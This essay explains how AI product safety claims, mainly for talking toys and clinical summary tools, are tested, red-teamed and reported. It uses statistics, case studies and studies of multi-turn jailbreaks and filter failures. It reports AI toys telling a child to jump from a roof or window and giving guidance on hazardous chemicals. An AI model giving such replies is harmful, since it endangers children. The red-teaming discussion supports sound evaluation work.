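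The Safety Washing Index, proposed in *Safety Washing* (2026), defines safety washing as the systematic overestimation of language models' safety by current evaluation methods, regardless of companies' motives. It describes five mechanisms that cause this overestimation and turns them into a rubric for auditors. It separates these failures from the ordinary problem that real users ask things the test didn't include. Under this definition, even a scrupulous deployer can pass on an overstated safety claim by trusting a bad test. The evidence for the five mechanisms comes from results that others had already published. It supports the claim that the mechanisms occur but doesn't show how often they affect claims such as those on a toy's box.

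### When silence is informative

How much a buyer should read into a missing test result depends on how often firms that test publish their results. Suppose half of all toymakers test their toys properly, and the rest have nothing to publish. If only 20% of the testers publish, a firm that publishes nothing still has a 44% chance of having tested, only slightly below the 50% a buyer would have assumed anyway. If 90% of the testers publish, that chance falls to 9%.

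Even among the well-known products in the AI Agent Index, only a handful had published safety results, so a lack of published results is fairly weak evidence about any one company. Toymakers hardly ever publish such results.

That rarity gives some support to the common objection that accusations of washing punish the firms that publish anything. FoloToy gave critics specific statements to challenge when it published an account of its fix and linked to PIRG's report. The maker of the plush toy that the BBC tested is unknown, so it has avoided such criticism.

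Lyon and Maxwell's 2011 paper *Greenwash* puts the objection into an economic model. A firm decides what environmental information to disclose, and an activist may audit the firm and penalise it for publishing the good news without the bad. More pressure from activists deters greenwashing but also leads some firms to disclose less.

A simplified, invented example shows why. A toymaker has one good test result and one bad one. Publishing only the good one would bring in $10,000, publishing both would lose it $2,000 in sales, and publishing neither would change nothing. Without critics, it publishes only the good result. If there is a 50% chance that critics expose the omission, and exposure would cost the firm $30,000, publishing only the good result loses $5,000 on average, so the firm publishes nothing. The critics have stopped the safety-washing, but parents still don't know about the bad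 result. Publishing both is the best choice only if silence costs the firm more than $2,000, for instance because a large shop won't stock toys without test results.

### Firms that go quiet about the environment

Companies seem to keep quiet about their environmental work, which is called *greenhushing*. The World Economic Forum (2022) reported a survey by the consultancy South Pole in which nearly a quarter of 1,200 firms did not plan to publicise their science-based emissions targets. Grist later reported that South Pole had found that about 70% of sustainability-minded companies were hiding their climate goals. The two figures are so far apart that they may not measure the same thing.

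It is harder to establish why firms go quiet. In *'Greenhushing' is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins*, Nieto-Garcia, Acuti and Khan examined the websites of 300 UK hotels and found no sustainability information on 62% of them. Managers they interviewed across service industries feared accusations of greenwashing, as the objection predicts. But the managers also lacked confidence that their measures worked, and managers with such doubts may be right to stay quiet. The website count doesn't show how many of the hotels without this information had done anything worth reporting.

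*Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2016) compared audits of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with the businesses' websites, and found that the firms communicated only 30% of the sustainability measures they practised. This is the best evidence here about small firms, but it suggests a different motive. The firms played down difficult issues on their websites to avoid making holidaymakers feel guilty. A toymaker could similarly keep quiet about how often its teddy bear discussed bondage in testing, because few parents want to read about that when they are buying a toy.

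Companies also stay quiet about sustainability for political reasons. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the Year of Greenhushing* (2025) cites a survey of 75 firms in which 85% had kept or expanded their sustainability programmes but only 16% had publicly said so. One large American company refused to discuss its electric vehicles with Trellis because it feared attracting President Trump's attention, so milder criticism of greenwashing would not have changed its decision.

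The NewClimate Institute, which assesses corporate climate plans, doubts that greenhushing is a trend. It objects that South Pole, which sells carbon credits, did not independently check what companies told it. In its own analyses of more than 70 corporate climate strategies, the institute found that companies were withdrawing unsupported claims but not well-supported ones. Danone, for example, stopped calling brands such as Evian carbon neutral and published a target for cutting methane emissions from fresh milk by 30% by 2030. Withdrawing unsupported claims is an improvement, and parents would lose nothing if a toymaker removed an unsupported "completely safe" from its box. But the institute studied major companies with staff to write replacement claims, and a firm of five might just delete the old one.

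Scrutiny can also make disclosure more honest. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* proposed that firms more exposed to criticism are less likely to publish only flattering figures. Related research on thousands of companies in 46 countries, summarised on a London School of Economics blog, found that scrutiny from civil society was a key factor in whether firms disclosed selectively. Most of those companies were also larger than a five-person firm, and a small toymaker that nobody is watching may feel little of this pressure until a reporter contacts it.

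The objection therefore gives critics good reason to choose their targets carefully, but not to stop criticizing. If a toymaker writes "we ran 200 conversations and 3 went wrong", critics should ask about the three. They should press harder on a toymaker that writes "our bear is safe", because it has given them nothing to check.

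## Disclosed test methods and the numbers they support

A company that sells a talking toy bear and writes "we ran 200 conversations and 3 went wrong" tells parents more than most of its competitors do, but it also has to describe the test for the number to be useful. The conversations may have been hour-long sessions with the bear now in the shops, or single questions put to last year's version. "Went wrong" may mean that the bear was rude, or that it explained how to light a match.

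### What belongs in a test report

Two recent documents cover most of what such a description needs. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which drew partly on a pilot in which over 30 companies tested real products. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is a 2025 checklist of 12 items and 39 sub-items for researchers who study chatbots that give health advice. Both are longer than a five-person toymaker needs. Most of what matters for a safety claim fits in nine lines, which Alder, the hypothetical toymaker that tested its fix on held-out conversations, might fill in like this:

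| Entry | Alder's answer |
|---|---|
| Application and model version | Alder Bear 2.3, with the supplier's dated model name |
| Date | 2 to 4 March 2026 |
| Definition of failure | The bear describes a sexual act, or tells the child where to find or how to use a dangerous object |
| Source of the test cases | 50 different twenty-minute conversations, scripted by parents |
| Number of trials | Each conversation once with the old version and once with the new |
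| Grader and error rate | A teacher, who caught 19 of 20 known failures and passed all 50 known good conversations |
| Pass mark | No failures with the new version (written down on 1 March) |
| All results | Old version: 6 failures in 50. New version: none in 50 |
| Held out? | Yes, nobody working on the fix had seen the conversations |

If Alder leaves out the model version, a parent can't tell whether the result applies to the bear on the shelf. According to one completed *CHART Checklist*, researchers who follow CHART must give each chatbot's name, version, and date of release or last update. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of chatbots' answers to parents about vitamin D, explains that the same chatbot name may refer to different underlying models over time. Kumma's buyers had this problem. Outside researchers can't always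 find the version. In *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, which one team completed for five chatbots, the entry for Copilot reads "version not specified". A deployer has less excuse for omitting it, because it chose the model and wrote the instructions.

The test date matters because results become outdated. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change to the model, the instructions or the connected systems, and running a smaller set on a schedule even if the firm has changed nothing.

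A firm that doesn't define failure before testing can choose the most flattering definition afterwards. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models on orthodontic questions, reports two rates for each model, one for all hallucinations (false or invented statements) and one for only those in the most consequential category. A salesman could quote either as "the hallucination rate". The rate also depends on the unit counted. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and Dubois report in *npj Digital Medicine* that clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If each note has 20 sentences and the errors fall at random, about a quarter of notes contain at least one.

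The source of the test cases determines which faults a test can catch. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, resembling what real users would type. It also warns that fixed sets of prompts are poorly suited to long conversations. Fifty single questions would have missed Kumma's worst behaviour, which came after a long lead-up. Prompts from testers who were trying to make the bear fail can expose such behaviour, but their failure rate is a poor estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use.

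IMDA wants firms to set the pass mark before testing, so that they don't choose one to fit the results. They may revise it later if they have evidence for the change and document it. The mark also needs to suit the severity of the harm. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so an application could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. That may be tolerable if the unsafe answers are occasional embarrassing remarks about politics. For severe harms, such as those involving self-harm, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", under which an application fails the test if it gives even one unsafe answer.

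Finally, a firm has to publish all its runs. A bear that fails in 5% of conversations has about an 8% chance of getting through 50 without a failure. If the firm runs the test nine times and publishes only the best run, it will more often than not publish a perfect score.

### How much a clean run can show

Alder's bear failed in 6 of 50 conversations before the fix and in none of the same 50 afterwards. This is good evidence that the fix helped. If it had done nothing, each of the six conversations that came out differently would have been as likely to fail with the new version as with the old, so the chance that all six would fail only with the old version is (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64.

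*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports a test of an AI prescription checker on 213 prescriptions, with and without extra information from the medicines' package inserts. Adding the information reduced the number of prescriptions with a hallucination from 42 to 10. Only the plain version hallucinated on 33 prescriptions, both versions did on 9, and only the improved version did on 1. These counts show that the remedy worked well, but also that it left a failure rate of 4.7% and may have introduced one new error, which a simple claim to have fixed the hallucinations would have hidden.

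Fifty conversations are much less useful for estimating how often the repaired bear still fails. If it fails in a share p of conversations, and each conversation is independent, the probability that n conversations in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. A bear that fails in 2% of conversations would therefore have a 36% chance of getting through all 50 without a failure and passing Alder's test.

The upper bound is the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out. By convention, statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would have produced a result this good less than 5% of the time. The bound is therefore the value of p for which

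(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For Alder's 50 conversations, the bound is 6% (5.8% without the approximation). If customers hold 10,000 conversations a day with the bear, the test result is consistent with almost 600 failures a day.

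The true rate could also be zero. The 6% is the highest rate consistent with the test, and Alder's best guess should be lower. But Alder can't honestly advertise a rate below 1%, because supporting that claim takes about 300 clean conversations. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The same arithmetic applies to some published results. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, cites one that found no fabricated responses to 60 questions from caregivers, which gives an upper bound of about 5% on the fabrication rate. Only one of the other ten studies had counted such errors. Stanford University (2026) describes a hospital tool that drafts summaries of patients' stays for their doctors. Doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries and judged none likely to cause severe harm or death, according to epocrates'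 *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). The upper bound on the rate of summaries that harmful is about 3%.

A large test that finds some failures can support a stronger claim than a small test that finds none. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of AI advice in African primary care, found hallucinations in 50 of 1,469 responses, or 3.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 4.5%. The upper limit of that interval is slightly lower than the upper bound from the 60 caregiver questions that produced no errors. The two studies counted different things, so this doesn't show which system is safer, but a buyer who prefers "zero errors" to "50 errors" without checking the number of trials is making a mistake.

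IMDA's recommended test sizes are modest by this standard. If 30 to 50 prompts produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is between 10% and 6%. With 100 to 200 prompts, it falls to between 3% and 1.5%. These sizes are fine for finding common faults, and the Starter Kit presents them as a minimum. But one of its footnotes underestimates how many prompts are needed to find rare faults. It gives roughly 10,000 prompts as enough to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 prompts, and a 99.99% chance takes about 92,000.

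### Independent trials and typical conversations

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose Alder had written 5 conversations and run each of them ten times. Repeating a conversation is useful because the bear may answer differently each time, and IMDA recommends it, but the 50 runs would still cover only 5 situations. If the runs of each script always came out the same way, Alder would have 5 independent trials instead of 50, and the upper bound would be about 45%.

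The research team that couldn't find Copilot's version recorded 450 chat sessions using three main prompts and two follow-ups. This is a sensible way to measure how much a chatbot's answers vary, but it provides little evidence of how the chatbot would answer the hundreds of other questions a patient might ask.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Suppose a talking toy bear fails in 0.5% of short conversations and 20% of hour-long ones, and a tenth of children's conversations last an hour. It would fail in about 2.5% of conversations overall, or nearly 250 times a day if it had 10,000 conversations a day. A firm that tests it with 50 short conversations has a 78% chance of seeing no failures. Testing more short conversations would give the firm a tighter bound only on the failure rate for short conversations.

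Samples from real use aren't necessarily representative either. In the hospital study, the 100 summaries with detailed feedback came from a pilot with 384 discharges. Doctors who comment may differ from those who don't, and they may comment on unusual cases. A firm can avoid this bias by choosing at random which conversations to grade, or it can state its claim narrowly ("in twenty-minute conversations scripted by parents") and let readers judge how well it applies to other settings.

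### When the grader makes mistakes

In every count so far, we have assumed that the grader is always right. Two numbers describe how often a grader errs. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes.

A grader's flags are a mixture of real failures it caught and good outputs it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

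Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a toymaker uses a language model to grade 1,000 conversations, and the model flags 65 as failures. Earlier checks showed that the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true failure rate is then (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. This means 20 conversations were real failures, and the grader caught 16 of them. It also wrongly flagged 49 of the 980 good conversations. If the toymaker published the raw 6.5%, it would be reporting more than three times the true failure rate.

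Missed failures distort the rate in the other direction, and a firm has less reason to look for them. A grader that passes everything will give any product a perfect score. If a grader never flags a good conversation but catches only 60% of the bad ones, 50 conversations without a flag give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 10% instead of 6%.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates it uses. If the same grader had flagged 3% of conversations, the formula would give a true rate of about −3%, which is impossible. Chance could explain this, or the grader's real specificity may be higher than the toymaker thought. When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can produce an error larger than the true failure rate. The practical remedy is for a person to recheck every flagged conversation and, to find missed failures, a random sample of the unflagged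 ones.

Language models are cheap graders, and IMDA accepts them as a supplement to human judgement. It warns that they can grade inconsistently, favour longer answers and share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect, and it advises having experts check a sample. The firm should also check the grader on failures from its own product, because a grader that catches errors planted by researchers may be worse at catching those a model makes on its own.

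In the prescription study, the two human graders agreed well, which is somewhat reassuring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.86 for the plain version and 0.81 for the improved one. But their grades could still be wrong, because graders with the same blind spot will miss the same things.

### Why retesting the complaint proves little

After a complaint, a firm naturally retries the prompts in it. If the bear still fails, that is enough to show the fix hasn't worked, without any statistics. A pass is only weak evidence that the fix worked because, as with Kumma, a crude word filter could produce it as easily as a thorough repair.

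If a thorough repair and a crude filter are equally likely at first, and they pass the complaint's prompts 99% and 98% of the time respectively, a pass raises the probability of a thorough repair from 50% to 50.3%. A second test could use 40 new prompts about dangerous objects, some of which mention lighters, stoves and candles. If the thorough repair fails on 1% of such prompts and the crude filter fails on 10%, the repair has a 67% chance of passing all 40 and the filter has a 1.5% chance. Passing all 40 would raise the probability of a thorough repair to about 98%.

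*CARE* (2026), which presents a safety layer that flags doubtful sentences in AI-written medical summaries, shows how to run a held-out test. The researchers used 70% of the cases to set the layer's thresholds and counted failures only on the remaining 30%. They set a limit of 15% in advance, and the average rate of failures to control hallucinations on the held-out cases ranged from 5.7% to 12.8% across five datasets. They repeated the random split 100 times so that the result didn't depend on one lucky split. A toymaker could do the same with a list of test conversations and a spreadsheet.

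Test cases no longer count as held out once engineers have used them to adjust the system, though. Alder's first repair failed on held-out conversations, and Alder kept working until the failures stopped. If its engineers read the failed conversations and adjusted the filter to suit them, Alder would need new ones for the final test. The 50 in its report count as held out only if nobody had used them in an earlier round. Alder should still keep the old prompts, including the ones from the complaint, and rerun them after every update to catch a fault that comes back.

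### Pieces Technologies and one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies (2023) published a failure rate that was later disputed. The Dallas company, whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment, announced in August 2023 that it had generated more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. It guaranteed its low rate by contract, and its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, expected the rate to fall below one error in a million summaries.

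By the time Texas investigated, the company was advertising much lower rates. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* lists two, under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two figures are equal, and a hundred times lower than the 2023 rate. A hospital couldn't tell from the number alone whether the product had improved a great deal or the company had changed what it counted.

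On 18 September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. He alleged that the company had made false and misleading statements about its products' accuracy and safety (Texas Attorney General, 2024). At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces patients' data in real time. Investigators found that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. Paxton's office gave no corrected rate and didn't explain how the investigators had reached their conclusion, so outsiders can't check either that conclusion or the company's figures.

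Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said the agreement did not mention its products' safety and concerned only how it reported hallucination rates under a severity scale it had developed itself. It added that no industry-wide scale existed for hospital summaries.

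The settlement imposed no fine and left the question of accuracy undecided, but it set conditions on future advertising. If Pieces uses a metric to describe its AI's output, it must disclose "the meaning or definition" of the metric and the method used to calculate it, according to the terms quoted in Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) explains that Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The company must also tell customers about its products' known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients, and about misuses that make errors more likely. These duties last five years, although Pieces pointed out that the state can end them after one.

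The disclosures define failure and describe the method, two of the most important parts of a test report. A hospital that has both can ask how many summaries were graded. By the rule of three, supporting a claimed rate below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 graded summaries with no severe hallucinations. With one severe hallucination, it would require about 470,000.

Pieces had more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, but grading them is slow. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports on a study in which a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label the hallucinations in one summary. At that pace, grading 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about a year of work for 230 people. Checking only for severe errors would be much faster, and software could do the first pass. But even software with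 a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 300 of 300,000 good summaries, so people would have to recheck the flagged ones. Any severe errors the software missed would make the severe error rate look lower than it was.

In 2023 the company also cited the low percentage of edits that clinicians made to its summaries. This is some evidence of accuracy, because doctors who know a patient are well placed to notice a mistake. But doctors are also busy, and may leave a summary unedited because they didn't read it closely.

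The summaries were also not independent. The first million came from about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 per patient, and a mistake about someone's allergies could easily carry over from one day's summary to the next. If errors clustered completely by patient, checking all million summaries and finding no errors would be equivalent to 72,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the error rate would then be about 1 in 24,000, four times the advertised rate.

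Pieces's rate may still have been accurate, and the company may have had evidence that it didn't publish. Its complaint about the lack of an industry standard was also fair, because hospitals can't easily compare vendors without one. But a company can publish its own definitions before a standard exists. Abridge, which also sells AI-written clinical notes, has published its guidelines for sorting unsupported claims by how far the transcript supports them and by severity (major, moderate or minimal).

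The 2023 claim of "less than 0.1%" would have been far easier to support. About 3,000 independent summaries without a severe hallucination would be enough. If checking a summary for severe errors takes five minutes, a clinician could grade them all in 250 hours.

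## What a red team tested and what it left out

Alder's 50 scripted conversations could only reveal faults that the parents who wrote them had thought of. If the bear gave an odd half-answer about kitchen knives, the script moved on to the next line, whereas a person would have asked again. *Red-teaming* means trying to make an application fail, usually by following up on whatever looks weak. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes it as a way for developers and providers to check their safeguards from an attacker's point of view.

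A red team looks for faults in a product but doesn't measure how often customers will run into them. A benchmark uses the same fixed questions for every product, so buyers can compare products, but the questions can't be adapted to any of them. A simulation of ordinary use is meant to match what customers say, so that its failure rate applies to them. A penetration test checks whether someone could break into the computers behind a product, perhaps to steal recordings of children. A toy bear could pass that test and still tell children where to find matches.

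A company can truthfully say "we red-teamed it" whether its founder asked the system five rude questions or it hired specialists for two weeks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, which has raised concerns that some exercises are mostly for show. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions amounted to little more than "make the AI behave badly", while others listed and defined categories of harm. Some published reports mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

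### Writing down the scope

Security testers have a habit worth copying. Before they start, they agree with the client on *rules of engagement*, which set the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate and the legal limits. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) finds that AI red-teaming hasn't yet shown the same commitment to coordination. A deployer can put much of the same information in a short public scope statement. Alder's might read:

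> Alder paid four testers (two teachers, a speech therapist and a software tester) to spend ten hours each trying to make Alder Bear 2.3 describe a sexual act or tell a child where to find or how to use a dangerous object. They imitated children aged four to eight, in English, in conversations of up to an hour. They used the bear as sold, knew what we had changed, and could adapt to it. We did not test Spanish, which the bear also speaks, or whether it encourages children to keep secrets. We had decided beforehand to stop after 40 hours, whatever the testers found. They found two failures, both more than half an hour into a conversation.

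The two failures don't contradict Alder's clean test, because none of the scripted conversations lasted more than twenty minutes. A Spanish-speaking family can also see that the result doesn't cover them. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends that red-teaming include longer conversations and several languages and dialects. It also recognises that smaller organisations have limited resources, but they can still list what they didn't test.

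Hours matter partly because testers improve. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), participants looked for biases against groups they belonged to. They struggled at first, but quickly developed sophisticated strategies once an attempt had worked. A one-hour session may end just as the testers are getting good at it. (The work also distressed them, which is a reason not to hand it to the newest employee and forget about it.)

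The rule for when to stop testing is easy to overlook, but it affects whether a red team finds a fault. Suppose a fault appears on average once every three hours of testing. A team has about a 72% chance of not seeing it in any given hour, so a firm that stops after its first clean hour will probably miss it. A team that commits to 40 hours is almost certain to find it.

The testers' access also affects the result. Testers who can read the bear's hidden instructions and see what its filter blocks can target their tests better than testers who have only the toy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that faults often escape detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources, and that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low. Safeguards also tend to look weaker against testers who can adapt to them, so the statement should specify whether the testers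 could.

### Why two teams can get different results

Feffer and colleagues tested how much a red team's instructions alone can change its results. They took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, and another AI system graded the responses.

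Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they didn't. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. A toymaker could therefore get a noticeably better result by changing its testers' instructions, even if the toy stayed the same.

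The examples came with the original instructions, so other features of those instructions may explain part of the gap. All the factors in the statistical analysis, models and instructions together, accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. Because AI did all the attacking, the experiment can't show how much two human teams would differ, and human teams would presumably vary in skill as well.

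Results also depend on what the team counts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first method got 392 responses to each harmful request and succeeded if the most promising one was harmful. The second got a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, at least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98% of the time, so the comparison couldn't establish which method was better. A toymaker can unintentionally make the same mistake, because the same week of testing could be reported as three of four testers getting past the bear's safeguards or as three of 2,000 attempts succeeding.

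The definition of harm can also distort the count. A team that counts harmless answers as failures will make a product look more dangerous than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that other researchers had used, and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

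### Forty turns instead of one

Conversation length deserves its own line in a scope statement because a small risk on each turn adds up. Call the chance of a bad reply on any one turn p. If turns are independent, the chance that a conversation of n turns contains at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.5% and n at 40, the chance of at least one failure in a conversation is about 18% (1 − 0.995^40). At two replies a minute, that conversation takes twenty minutes. A firm that tested the same bear with 100 single questions would have a 61% chance of seeing no failures, and could then honestly report a clean result even though about 18% of 40-turn conversations go wrong.

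Turns in a real conversation aren't independent. If one bad reply tends to lead to others, the same number of bad replies falls in fewer conversations, and the 18% estimate is too high. It is too low if safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. For example, if the risk is 0.5% per turn for the first 20 turns and 2% for the next 20, the chance of at least one bad reply rises to about 40%.

PIRG saw this kind of weakening in Kumma, and researchers have since measured it in other systems. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had an AI system play a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or for information about building weapons. The three models they tested gave safe first replies 85% to 100% of the time. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the fifty-first it was 15%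 to 44%. They used only two requests and one automated grader, and few children are as persistent as their simulated user, so the exact percentages don't transfer to a toy. But a toy's replies would probably also become less safe as a conversation continued, since this happened with every model and both requests. *Alignment Is Local* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that single-turn tests understated the risk by roughly 20 percentage points.

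A separate filter may not catch the unsafe material that a model lets through. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 such filters on texts of different lengths. WildGuard-7B caught 86% of unsafe material in the shortest texts but only 14% in texts of roughly 3,000 words, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 84% to 81%. A toymaker can avoid some of this decline by having the filter check each reply separately, but the filter then can't take into account that a harmless-looking question follows twenty minutes of worrying ones.

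Suppliers are working on the problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no starting levels for these scenarios, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The updates were to ChatGPT, so a toymaker that rents a model from OpenAI would have to test whether its own product had benefited.

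### What Common Sense Media's 27% can support

Common Sense Media's finding that 27% of AI toys' outputs were not appropriate for children is probably the best-known failure rate for such toys. *AI products need a key benchmark*, on the organisation's website, describes red-teaming by human experts as the starting point of its product evaluations. For *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), its researchers talked to three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, through accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They put specific questions to the toys in structured scenarios and also played with them freely. They judged the content against the organisation's own rubric, which covered drugs, risky advice, unsafe role-play and poor boundaries as well as sex and violence.

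The transcripts are strong evidence that the toys could fail. A tester using an eight-year-old's account told Miko 3 about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from, as a real eight-year-old might well do. The toy suggested a tree, a bench, "your roof, or a window", and added a reminder to be safe. Bondu responded appropriately when a tester made statements about self-harm, and flagged them for parents. In the next exchange, which a shorter test would have missed, it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and flagged nothing.

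The 27% is harder to use because the assessment doesn't give the number of outputs, the results for each toy or the length of the conversations, and it doesn't separate the structured questions from the free play. The mix of the two can change the overall rate a great deal. In a hypothetical test, half the outputs answer questions about sensitive subjects and half come from free play. If 50% of the first group and 4% of the second are inappropriate, the overall rate is 27%. For a child who raised sensitive subjects only a tenth of the time, the rate would be under 9%.

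Common Sense Media's press release says that "27% of AI toy outputs were inappropriate for kids", which a parent could easily take as a description of everyday play. If that were the everyday rate, and replies were independent, about four in five conversations with five replies would contain something inappropriate. The assessment also compares the figure with a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys said a toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher. But the 4% is a share of parents, not of outputs. The poll is also weak evidence, since 33% of those parents weren't sure whether it had happened.

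The assessment covers toys designed for children as young as three, but no test account had a stated age below six. The 27% figure therefore adds little support to the advice not to buy AI toys for children of five and under. That advice rests mainly on arguments about attachment and child development, which may be sound.

The assessment supports the claim that guardrails on these three toys left serious gaps when adult researchers probed them. Parents can't use it to decide which toy is safest, and a maker that later announces a fix can't use it as the "before" figure. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, from later in 2026, explains that testers often run the same prompt several times. Publishing those counts for each toy would let a maker or critic repeat the test after a repair.

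### "Experts tried and failed, so it is safe"

A firm whose red team found nothing will want to say so, and its argument is reasonable. If the bear still had the fault, these testers would probably have found it. They didn't, so the bear probably doesn't have it.

How much a clean result should reassure a parent depends on how likely the team was to find the fault, which is the "probably" in the first step. If a parent initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the fault remains, and the team would find it 95% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 3%. If the team would find it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 32%, and the parent has learned very little. A parent can't tell from the word "experts" which kind of team did the testing, because an expert on biological weapons may not know how a four-year-old changes the subject.

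The testers' skill does affect what a red team's result shows. R.J. Cross of PIRG told The New York Times that her team had got past the Kumma bear's guardrails with very basic prompts, which is stronger evidence of weak guardrails than a success by professional hackers would have been. By the same reasoning, a bear whose guardrails hold up against professionals has passed a harder test than one tested only by the company's marketing staff.

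A firm that claims a fix can check its testers' ability unusually well because it still has the old version. It can give each tester both versions without saying which is which. If the testers can't break the old version, their failure to break the new one isn't evidence that the fix worked. If all five of five testers break the old version and none breaks the new one, the firm has real evidence. By the same logic as the rule of three, five out of five is still compatible with testers who each find such a fault only 55% of the time, but five such testers working independently would all miss it less than 2% of the time. However, a fault that has survived a repair may be harder to find than the original, so the testers' results on the old version may overstate their ability to find it.

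The argument therefore holds when the testers were looking for the harm in question, had at least as much access and time in each conversation as a customer, could adapt to the fix, and had shown that they could find faults of that kind. Even then, it covers only the harms they looked for in the version they tested. Feffer and colleagues likewise argue that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms its instructions didn't cover.

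The red team's result also supports a claim that failures are "rare" better than a claim that they "never" happen. Alder's testers spent 40 hours with the bear. If 2,000 families each use it for half an hour a day, children will spend 1,000 hours talking to it on the first day. Much larger firms have also found problems in use that their testing missed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods had revealed unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had not detected. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it saw and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

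### Does publishing the scope help attackers?

A deployer may object that disclosing what it didn't test would help attackers choose targets. The worry is reasonable for some products. If a firm sells an agent that can issue refunds and announces that nobody has tested it in Portuguese, somebody may soon try to exploit it in Portuguese.

But a scope statement contains much less than an attacker needs. Salmani and Lewis published their method and overall results but withheld the harmful prompts, the unsafe responses and the full conversations. Feffer and colleagues suggest that when the exact instructions are too risky to release, a firm can describe features such as their length, the harms they cover and their use of examples. They kept their own collection of attacks private and offered it on request to researchers and to safety teams at the affected companies. A small deployer could publish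 its testing hours, languages and exclusions without the prompts.

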